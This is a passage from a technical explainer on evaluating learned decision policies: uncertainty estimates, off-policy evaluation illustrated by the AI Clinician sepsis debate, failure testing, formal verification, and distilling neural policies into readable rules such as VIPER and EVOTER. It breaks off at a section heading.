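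All the intervals were meant to cover 95% of outcomes. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. In the hardest tests, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and no method was consistently better than the others. Methods based on decision trees gave intervals that stopped changing beyond the range of the training data. Some Gaussian processes kept full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but underestimated their size.

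Unlike the other methods, weighted conformal prediction can abstain, and it did so on 85% of cases in the hardest tests. It abstained just as often with exact weights as with estimated ones, so the cause was a lack of relevant records rather than poorly estimated weights. On the concrete data, only 67% of the predictions it did make covered the true outcome.

These results also make it hard to choose a method in advance. Improvements on data like the training data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements in the hardest tests. In those tests, the choice of kernel for a Gaussian process, a choice that RIO also requires, raised or lowered coverage by up to 47 percentage points. None of the tests included a search that could select actions the models overrated, so coverage could be worse for an optimized policy.

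Other recent tests are less complete but had similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adjusted the confidence of satellite-image classifiers on clear images, then tested them on images with heavy cloud. On the cloudy images, the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.400 before the adjustment and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped somewhat, and a Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), ensembles did not always beat a single model, which had the best calibration on one of two tabular datasets even under distribution shift.

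Singh's test comes closest to policy search. It concerns offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from existing records without new trials. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot in a learned simulator and penalized disagreement among five predictors (*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*). Singh compared this disagreement with the published simulator's actual errors on recordings of the robot.

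Over simulated runs of 100 steps, the disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. This fits an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues (2022), cited in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, that prediction error and this kind of uncertainty are usually highly correlated in unfamiliar regions.

The predicted standard deviations were far too small. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. To reach 68%, the standard deviations would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step and 42 times as large after 368. Because this factor grows with the length of the run, no single penalty can correct it, although a designer could make up for a constant factor by choosing a heavier penalty.

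Singh found several causes. The five predictors share 89% of their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The software also feeds all of them the same averaged prediction at each step, so their disagreement doesn't build up as the error does. Letting each predictor continue from its own predictions raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%. Five fully separate models reached 60%, but in a test of only four runs.

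The simulator's separate estimate of chance was even less useful. Its training formula adds the estimated variance to the squared error, which pushes the estimate towards zero in any environment. Li and colleagues instead interpreted the low values as a sign that the robot's environment involves little chance.

Rescaling the published simulator's standard deviations for each run length, as in conformal prediction, brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation of the prediction close to 68%. At 100 steps, only 84% fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Results were mixed for models tested on recordings not used to train them.

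Singh's study is the work of one independent researcher and covers one robot walking on flat ground. Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how much harm the wrong error estimates would do, and nobody outside the original team knows which recordings trained the published simulator. But Lawal and colleagues also found, in ensembles for quite different tasks, that disagreement ranked errors well but estimated their size poorly. The best-supported use of disagreement is therefore to decide which recommendations a person should examine first. Using it to estimate the likely size of the error is much riskier.

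### Errors outside the interval

An uncertainty estimate can reveal some prediction errors, mostly those where different surrogates would extrapolate differently, but not a causal error, because the surrogate predicts the records correctly. In the hospital example, the drug given mainly to the sickest patients seemed to cut recovery by 21 percentage points. The 95% interval for this effect runs from −34 to −8 with 100 patients in each group, and from about −22 to −20 with 10,000 in each. The true effect, averaged equally over severe and mild patients, is +15, so more data narrow the interval without moving it toward the true effect. Conformal intervals would not reveal the error either, because their coverage on new records from the same hospital would look fine.

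Uncertainty estimates also don't cover objectives that the model doesn't predict. For example, an interval around predicted carbon emissions doesn't measure the lost harvest, however well calibrated it is.

Unexamined situations are a partial exception. A programmer can compute the uncertainty for millions of possible contexts and list the most uncertain, which may reveal a kind of district that nobody had thought about. But if the surrogate confidently predicts a terrible outcome there, the district will be near the bottom of the list. To find it, the programmer must also sort the contexts by predicted outcome.

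## Evidence from outside the search: past records and fresh test runs

All the uncertainty estimates above depend on the surrogate or on its errors in known cases. Two other sources of evidence do not need a surrogate: records of cases in which people happened to act as the policy would have, and fresh runs of the policy in a simulator or a small trial.

### Reweighting past records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how well a policy would do. The basic method, importance sampling, uses the same weights as weighted conformal prediction. It excludes records in which the action differs from the policy's, and gives more weight to matching records in which the action was unlikely.

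In the earlier hospital example, doctors gave a drug to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. To evaluate the policy "always give the drug", each severe patient who received it counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times, and each mild one counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. Of these patients, 45 severe and 9 mild ones recovered, so the estimated recovery rate is

(45 × 1.11 + 9 × 10) / 200 = 70%

The same calculation for never giving the drug yields 55%. The weighted estimates correctly show that the drug raises recovery by 15 points, whereas in the raw figures it appeared to lower recovery by 21 points. But if the records leave out severity, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so all the weights are 2 and the estimates return to the raw 54% with the drug and 75% without it. Importance sampling removes a causal error only when the records contain the reasons for past decisions.

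Treatment usually takes a series of decisions, so the weight becomes a product over all the steps. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the estimate as:

w_i = Π_t [π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)]

V = (1/n) × Σ w_i G_i

For patient i, s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action the doctor took and G_i is the outcome. π is the probability that the policy would choose that action in that state, and π_b is the probability that the doctors would. Most learned policies always choose the same action in the same state, so π is either 1 or 0. If the policy disagrees with the doctor at any step, the patient's weight becomes zero and the patient drops out of the estimate.

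Suppose doctors had two options at each of ten steps and chose each half the time. A fixed policy would agree with all ten choices in 1 of every 1,024 records. Of 10,000 records, about ten would match, each with a weight of 1,024. If the policy's true success rate is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 25 percentage points, and it exceeds 100% whenever ten or more matching patients do well. With twenty steps, fewer than one record in a million would match.

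Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes and cuts the standard error in the example to about 15 points, but it introduces some bias in small samples.

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many records an estimate really depends on:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Ten patients with equal weights and 9,990 with zero weight give an ESS of 10. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 give an ESS of 100/66, or about 1.5. A low ESS is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The estimate can still be wrong when the ESS is high, because the ESS depends only on the weights. For example, a hundred equally weighted patients have an ESS of 100 even if they were all unusually healthy.

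Researchers often soften the policy, for example by assuming it takes its preferred action 99% of the time and another action otherwise. Every record then has a nonzero weight, but this adds little information. In the ten-step example, the full matches still carry about 90% of the total weight, and the ESS rises only from about 10 to about 12.

The doctors' probabilities are also unknown and have to be estimated. If the true chance is 50% at each step and the estimate is 45%, a ten-step weight comes out nearly three times too large. Sun and Tang (2025) note in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that shorter steps add factors to the product, which makes the estimates noisier. Most studies of sepsis, an infection that causes organs to fail, use four-hour steps. By Sun and Tang's estimates, policies with steps of one or two hours did best overall, so longer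 steps may make a policy worse even though they make it easier to evaluate. They had to cap the weights to compare step lengths at all, and they left out one method of estimating the doctors' probabilities because it gave a low ESS.

### Adding a model and a lower bound

The doubly robust estimator combines the records with a surrogate. For a single decision it is

V = (1/n) × Σ [f(C_i, π(C_i)) + w_i × (O_i − f(C_i, A_i))]

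Here f is the surrogate's prediction, π(C_i) is the policy's action, and A_i and O_i are the recorded action and outcome. The first term predicts the result of the policy's action, and the second corrects that prediction by the surrogate's error on matching records. If the surrogate predicts 80% recovery but the matching patients recovered 15 points less often than predicted, the estimate is 65%.

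The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the surrogate or the estimated probabilities are right. But over a long series of decisions, the correction depends on the same few matching records and may not remove the surrogate's overestimate of the policy. Gottesman and colleagues saw this with a sepsis policy, which did better than the doctors according to the weighted doubly robust estimate but not according to an estimator that used no model.

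People deciding whether to adopt a policy may care less about the best estimate than about a high-confidence lower bound, a figure that the true value exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. If every weighted outcome lies between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

lower bound = estimate − b × √(ln 20 / 2n)

With a maximum weight of 1,024 and 10,000 records, the amount to subtract is 12.5, although a success rate must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing that amount to 0.05 would take about 630 million records.

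Researchers therefore often use the bootstrap. They draw new samples from the records, with replacement, recalculate the estimate each time and take a low percentile of the results as the lower bound. This bound is much tighter but only approximate. For example, if all ten matching patients survived, every new sample that contains any of them will give an estimate of 100% survival, so the lower bound will also be 100%.

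### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, ran into most of these difficulties. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Every four hours, it recommends one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels.

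The team used 80% of 17,083 intensive-care stays in Boston. They sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. They then calculated the best treatment for each state, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100.

The researchers repeated this 500 times with different groupings and chose the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower bound on the remaining 20% of the data. They calculated the bounds with weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. Choosing the best of 500 policies risks overestimating its value (the optimizer's curse), so they rightly tested the chosen policy on separate data from 79,073 stays in other American hospitals. The median estimated value there was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended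 ones. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the work, announced that the system had matched or beaten doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

Those values look less convincing as death rates. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximation for scores of this type:

V ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m)

where m is the death rate, T is the number of steps and γ is a discount that makes later outcomes count for less. With the AI Clinician's discount of 0.99 and 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17%. That is close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Even without the discount, it would mean a death rate below 8%. Better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to save that many patients, especially as new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality for more than a decade.

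### What the critics found

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped design the AI Clinician, had already helped Gottesman and colleagues document the problem. Together they trained a similar policy on the Boston database and examined the weights. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

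The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusually healthy. Under one estimator, a policy of never giving either treatment seemed to beat both the doctors and the learned policy, because the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem with critical patients. Doctors almost always treat them, so an evaluation of a policy that withholds treatment gives almost no weight to their records, which include most of the deaths. The study did not use off-policy evaluation for this reason.

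The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses and got a U-shaped curve, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. They got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends mostly small doses tends to produce this curve whether or not it is good.

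Small modelling choices also changed the recommendations. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The AI Clinician uses 750 groups, so its figure may differ. Its designers tested a related choice by trying 500 groupings for estimating the doctors' behaviour. The policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66% of them.

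In 2019, Jeter and three colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician, in which they found that never treating patients usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this estimate covers only the healthiest patients, and that the same bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's score because the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This is a reasonable defence against that particular bias, but they also concede that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above the doctors, which makes a high score weak evidence for any policy.

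Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that their policy chooses only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This limits distribution shift at each step but helps the evaluation little. If doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, only 1 record in 8,000 will match the policy for three steps in a row.

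Their reply was stronger on replication. Jeter's group built its own model and used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so its results did not show how the AI Clinician would behave.

The dispute also raised the problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment. Jeter's group presented a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while the doctors hardly increased the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues answered that external factors probably explained this. They may well be right, but then other decisions in the data may also have unrecorded reasons, and importance sampling assumes there are none. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that doctors who know more than the records contain may get better results than a policy with a higher estimated value.

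Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and that it needed testing on current patients.

### Where the work stands

Researchers continued to rely on similar estimates. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reports that a successor, AI Clinician II, scored higher than both the doctors and the original AI Clinician under three estimators. The weight of a single patient's record could reach ten billion before a cap applied.

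*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's original designers, defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. In 984,269 recorded situations, doctors made such decisions 21,489 times and the AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times. Retraining the AI Clinician with penalties for these decisions reduced its total to 18,929.

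The same study estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the doctors at 0. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, and a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients die. Neither estimate is believable, since about one in five patients died in the Boston data. The policy with the near-perfect score also made thousands of recommendations that its own designers consider dangerous. Counting these recommendations requires no weights, so the count is more informative than the estimated values, although Festor and colleagues caution that doctors may have had reasons for some of these decisions that are missing from the data.

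The team has since prepared to use the policy in hospitals. In XP1, a study in four British intensive care units, they showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors. In XP2, the policy would run in real time at the bedside, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study as not yet enrolling, while AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry last updated in February 2023, gives its status as unknown. XP1 tested the software and its safety, and XP2 is meant to test whether bedside use is practical, so neither study can show whether patients do better.

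Some newer studies include safeguards in response to the criticism. For example, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluates a random policy alongside the learned ones; if the random policy also scores well, the evaluation is faulty.

### Reading the records that matter most

If an estimate depends on 25 patients, a doctor can read all 25 files. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) mentions a 2020 proposal for this kind of check, which identifies the moments in the records that most affect the evaluation.

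A simple way to find influential records is to leave out each one in turn and recalculate the estimate. Suppose ten patients match the policy, and one of them has as much weight as the other nine together. That patient survived, as did five of the other nine. The weighted estimate is (9 + 5)/18, or 78%, but without that patient it falls to 5/9, or 56%. A reviewer would start with that patient's file. If the match is due to a mistyped dose, or if the patient was already recovering, there is little reason to believe the higher figure.

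The file may also contain the doctor's reason for the treatment, which the database often lacks and no statistical test can recover. But finding no problems in a file doesn't make the sample any larger. The review also covers only patients whose treatment matched the policy, so it can't show how the policy would affect the others. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) addresses this gap by having clinicians examine the course of illness that a model predicts for individual patients under the policy. Clinicians can spot implausible predictions, but even the plausible ones are a model's output rather than observed outcomes.

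### Test runs and the rule of three

In a test run, the policy makes the decisions itself, so nobody has to reweight anything. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

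p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence (the rule of three). One failure in the 300 raises that bound to 1.6%. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

The rule requires independent runs drawn from the situations where people will use the policy. Three hundred neighbouring land cells with the same soil and climate may amount to only a few independent tests. The rule also requires the tester to choose the policy before seeing the results. If 100 candidate policies each fail 1% of the time, about five will pass all 300 runs, so picking a policy because it passed reintroduces the optimizer's curse. Repairing a policy after each failure and repeating the same runs has a similar effect.

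Trials on people are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If 60 patients complete a trial without serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be 5%. Showing a benefit takes far more patients. A randomised trial needs about 2,600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 17%.

A simulator makes it practical to do many runs, but the bound then holds only for the simulator. In the land-use case, BLUE could serve as a partly independent test of the final policy, because checking one policy takes far fewer runs than searching for one. This would reveal the surrogate's errors, but not BLUE's own.

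### Simulators learned from records

Sepsis has no trusted simulator of this kind, so researchers learn one from the records, and the evaluation again depends on a model. Komorowski and colleagues tested theirs by simulating 2.5 million courses of illness under the doctors' own treatment. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. This close match provides little evidence about a policy that treats patients differently, because the test used the treatments the model had learned from.

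Gottesman and colleagues found that such a model can greatly overestimate the value of a new policy. Their learned model estimated a value of around 70, when 50 would already have meant no deaths at the usual length of stay.

A learned model may also give nearly the same estimate for different policies. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) evaluated four combinations of a learned policy and the doctors' decisions. The importance-sampling estimates ranged from 7.63 to 12.1, while the model's estimates ranged only from 9.34 to 9.36. Either the model missed real differences or importance sampling produced false ones, and determining which would require data from new patients.

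Robotics researchers face the same difficulty. *WoVR* warned of false success signals, which would make 300 successful runs worthless as evidence. As in training, short runs that start from recorded states are more trustworthy than long ones.

Even in a good simulator, a policy's average success may not reveal the harm it causes. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces a set of tests called MedGym, found that treatments can become more effective without becoming safer, so testers should count dangerous events separately.

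### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most of its runs on ordinary situations. One hazard defined by Festor and colleagues gives an idea of how much time a more targeted search can save. In this hazard, a patient with low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in circulation receives no fluid. Patients were in this condition in 661 of the 984,269 recorded situations, and doctors gave no fluid in 356 of those 661. Someone sampling all the situations at random would need to check about 2,800 on average to find one such decision, compared with about two for someone sampling only from the 661. This roughly 1,500-fold gain requires knowing in advance which situations to check.

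Adversarial testing directly addresses the problem of unexamined situations by holding the policy fixed and automatically searching for the situation that produces the worst result. For the land-use policy, a programmer could search for the combination of land shares, location and year that leads to the highest predicted emissions.

The worst case may be so unlikely that nobody needs to worry about it. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, therefore looks for the most probable way to fail. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors or another pilot's manoeuvres. It scores higher when the system fails and lower for each improbable disturbance it uses:

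score = failure bonus + Σ ln p(x_t)

where p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at step t.

Suppose a failure requires one particular disturbance out of ten equally likely ones at each of five steps. Random testing needs 100,000 runs on average to produce it. If the simulator shows after each step whether the system has moved closer to failure, a search can try the ten options one step at a time and find the failure in at most 50 trials. Without this signal, the search has no such advantage over random testing.

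Finding a failure through a search doesn't show how often failures happen. To estimate that, the tester can sample dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this with the importance weights described earlier. The weights are reliable here because the tester sets the sampling probabilities, but they still depend on knowing how common each situation is in reality. Suppose 0.1% of situations are dangerous, and the policy fails 30 of 300 tests on them. Failures in dangerous situations then make up about 0.01% of all cases. If the policy also passes all 300 tests on ordinary situations, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is still about 1%, because 300 passes can't rule out a failure rate that high in ordinary situations.

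When the simulator is learned, the search for failures tends to find situations where the simulator is wrong, just as policy search does. Many of the failures it finds may therefore be false alarms, so someone has to check them against real cases or a more accurate simulator.

### Formal verification

Testing covers a finite number of situations, while formal verification tries to prove a property for every situation in a defined set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the simplest version, which checks one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y, and the verifier determines whether any input in X leads the network to an output in Y. For land use, X could be all cells with at least 60% crops, and Y all recommendations that remove more than half of those crops.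 The verifier either proves that the network never makes such a recommendation for these cells or returns a cell for which it does.

Exact methods treat this as a logical puzzle, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate bounds on the output instead. Suppose part of a policy computes x − 0.5x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and the output must never exceed 0.8. A simple bounding method treats the two terms separately. The first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so the method gives an upper bound of 1 and the proof fails, even though the true maximum is 0.5. If the verifier splits the range of x at 0.5, the upper bounds become 0.5 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half, which proves the property. Large networks can require a huge number of splits. The land-use network is probably small enough for an exact check.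 Decision trees are even easier to check, which is one reason to turn a network into rules.

A proof about single decisions needs no model of the environment, but it doesn't cover what the decisions lead to. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still end in disaster as small errors build up. Proving that a series of decisions never leads to a dangerous state requires knowing how the environment responds, or at least having reliable limits on its response. The calculated bounds also widen with every step and often become too loose to prove anything. Only three of the methods in the survey's main comparison handle several steps.

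If the description of the environment comes from a surrogate, the surrogate's errors carry over to the proof. The straight line fitted to doses 1 to 3 rises with every dose, so a verifier could correctly prove that every dose from 1 to 10 has a predicted benefit of at least 9, even though patients who received dose 10 would get no benefit.

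## Turning a neural policy into rules

People can read decision trees and rule sets, which are also easier to verify than neural networks. A rule set is a list of if-then rules, usually with a default action at the end. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, and each path from the first test to a final action (a leaf) amounts to one rule.

Rules can describe a network that people will use, or they can replace it. A search can also look for rules directly, without a network. How closely the rules need to match a network depends on which of these approaches is used. Suppose some rules match the recommendations of a land-use network in 95% of the 24,204 test cells. If people will use the network, a reviewer who approved the rules hasn't seen what the network recommends in the other 1,210 cells. If the rules replace the network, mismatches do harm only where the rules' recommendations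 are worse. If the search produced the rules directly, there is no network to match, but good rules may be harder to find.

Most of the methods below get rules by distillation, which means fitting a simpler model to imitate a network. Training a tree directly often works badly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) tests an existing direct method on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The method reached a reward of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while trees that imitated a trained network scored the full 200. The likely reason is that networks are easier to train, so a tree can often copy a policy that tree-learning methods would not have found.

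### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama called their method VIPER, and much later work builds on it. *MAVIPER* (2022), for example, extends it to several controllers acting at once. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the network in the task, and record each state it reaches and the action it takes there.
2. Fit a decision tree to these records.
3. Run the tree in the task, and record the states it reaches.
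4. Work out which action the network would take in each of those states, and add these cases to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records, and return to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER tests all the trees and keeps the best one.

Steps 3 and 4 come from an earlier method called DAgger. They are necessary because the tree and the network reach different states. A good network never lets the pole tilt far, so its runs contain no examples of how to recover from a large tilt. A tree fitted only to those runs will make small mistakes that increase the tilt, which causes another distribution shift because the tree soon reaches states unlike any in its training data.

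Suppose the tree has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step of a 200-step run. If it always recovers immediately, it gets an average of 0.2 steps wrong. If its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states from which it never recovers, it gets an average of about 19 steps wrong.

The tree has to be run somewhere safe, such as a simulator. A cart-pole simulator is easy to write, but the only simulators for sepsis are learned ones, which can be wrong in states that only the tree reaches. The extra steps are unnecessary when decisions don't affect later contexts. For instance, if a land-use policy makes one recommendation for each cell, the cells are the same whichever policy is used.

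VIPER's own addition is to give more weight to states in which a wrong action is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in s. Suppose the network would collect another 100 points from either of two states. In one, the pole is nearly upright and a wrong push still leaves 98 points, so the weight is 2. In the other, a wrong push ends the run with no further points, so the weight is 100. VIPER draws the second state 50 times as often when selecting training cases, so the tree's limited number of branches is used mostly for states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

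Bastani and colleagues use a constructed example to prove that counting matching actions can rank policies in the wrong order. In one version, a corridor has a prize of 30 points behind a door near its left end and one of 29.5 points at its right end. The network walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always goes left matches the network at every step except one, but it misses the door and gets nothing, while a policy that always goes right gets 29.5 points despite matching the network almost nowhere.

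Some kinds of reinforcement learning produce the values V and Q as a by-product, but evolving a policy with ESP doesn't. The surrogate's predicted outcomes could replace them. However, the tree would then get too little training in states where the surrogate underestimates the harm of a dangerous action.

The weights make the trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, with the ball and paddle described by seven numbers, VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. For cart-pole, a single test with two leaves was enough. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Nobody can read a tree of that size from end to end, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could verify. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision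 Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### A fault that distillation introduced

In a simplified version of Pong, where a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the floor, a decision tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. But when Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that it never loses, the verifier found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it.

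They traced the problem to a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to select a safer action there, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof took less than five seconds but relies on an exact description of how the ball moves.

The original network did not fail in this case, so the distillation introduced the fault. This is a real error worth catching if the tree will replace the network, but a false alarm if the tree only describes it. The network might also have had faults that the tree did not copy, and Bastani and colleagues had no way to check for them.

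### Rules that don't copy every action

Rules that replace a network don't have to match it everywhere, and allowing differences can make them simpler. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, take advantage of cases in which several actions are equally good. Their simplest example is a grid of 400 cells where the goal is the top right corner. In most cells, going up is as good as going right. If the records contain an arbitrary choice between the two for each cell, a rule-extraction program will need many rules to reproduce those choices. If the records list both actions as correct, the program can choose whichever gives the simpler rules.

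The researchers use the probabilities the network assigns to actions to judge which ones are equally good. They then run the rules in the task and refine them if performance is too low, because a mismatch between the rules and the network may be harmless in one state but ruin the whole run in another.

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, also begin by training a decision tree to imitate the network. They then prune the tree and adjust its numbers to improve its results in the task, whether or not this makes it more like the network. In one task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Their rules differed from the network in about 8.1% of states but still got the car out in 99.8% of runs.

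Once someone has adjusted rules in this way, they are a new policy and no longer a reliable description of the old one. The car example also shows that explicit rules can be hard to read. One of its two conditions is

|0.96 − 0.63/x² + 0.28/v − 0.22xv| ≤ 0.36

where x and v are rescaled versions of the car's position and speed. Anyone can calculate whether this holds, but few people could say what it means for the car.

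### EVOTER

EVOTER, the method Shahrzad and colleagues used for the diabetes policy, evolves rule sets directly, so it needs no network to imitate. Each rule has an action and one or more conditions, all of which must hold for the rule to apply. A condition compares a feature of the situation with a constant or another feature. It can multiply the features by coefficients, raise them to a power or use their earlier values, such as a patient's average blood pressure four minutes ago. In some tasks the first rule that applies decides the action, while in others all the rules that apply contribute actions with different weights.

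Evolution proceeds much as in ESP, except that parents exchange rules instead of network weights. EVOTER chooses at random among three ways of combining them:

- The child takes the first part of one parent's list and the last part of the other's.
- At each position in the list, the child takes the rule of one parent or the other.
- The child copies one parent, and its rules for a certain action also receive the conditions of a rule for the same action from the other parent, which makes them more specific.

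Mutations then change single elements, such as a number, a comparison sign, an action, a whole condition or the order of the rules. EVOTER rejects any mutation that would create a contradiction, such as "older than 65 and younger than 50", or a redundant condition.

It also counts how often each rule applies and leaves out unused rules when it creates the next generation. In one example, removing unused rules from a finished set cut it from 47 rules to 29, of which about four apply to a typical patient. Shahrzad and colleagues call the shorter set functionally equivalent, but this is certain only for the roughly 300 patients in the data. A removed rule might apply to a new patient, and without it that patient could receive a different recommendation.

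Their best example of a readable policy is for cart-pole:

1. If 0.11 × v³ < 0.87 × θ, push left.
2. Otherwise, push right.

Here v is the cart's velocity and θ is the angle of the pole. If θ is 0.1, the right side of the comparison is 0.087, so the policy pushes left when v is below about 0.92. Because the velocity is cubed, it has little effect when the cart is slow and a large effect when the cart is fast. Doubling v makes the left side eight times as large. The rule also clearly shows that the policy ignores two of its four inputs, the cart's position and the pole's rotation speed, so a reviewer might test whether the cart can drift off the end of its track. The ignored inputs would be much harder to notice from a network's weights.

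However, even a two-line policy is unclear unless its inputs are defined precisely, and Shahrzad and colleagues do not say whether a positive angle means that the pole leans left or right. If it meant right, the policy would push the cart left, out from under the pole, and the pole would fall. A positive angle presumably means that the pole leans left, but readers have to work this out from physics.

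Rules also make it easy to compare policies. The team evolved a second policy for the same task against a surrogate, and it pushes right if 0.16 × v³ > 0.89 × θ and left otherwise. Dividing by the coefficients shows that the first policy switches direction at v³ = 7.9θ and the second at v³ = 5.6θ. With θ at 0.1, they disagree only for velocities between about 0.82 and 0.92.

An ordinary decision tree cannot express either policy exactly, because each of its tests compares one feature with a constant. It approximates the curved boundary with a series of steps. In a comparison by Shahrzad and colleagues, a tree with four levels of tests was still a poor fit.

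They also claim that EVOTER's rule sets are at least ten times smaller than decision trees of similar accuracy, and sometimes thousands of times smaller. The largest ratios are not credible. For recognizing human activities from phone sensors, they report 35 conditions for EVOTER and 262,143 tests for a decision tree. They trained on about 7,200 records, and a standard tree can't have more tests than training records, because each test has to separate at least one record from the others. A full tree with 18 levels has 262,143 tests, so they probably calculated the number from the tree's depth instead of counting.

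### NeuroRule

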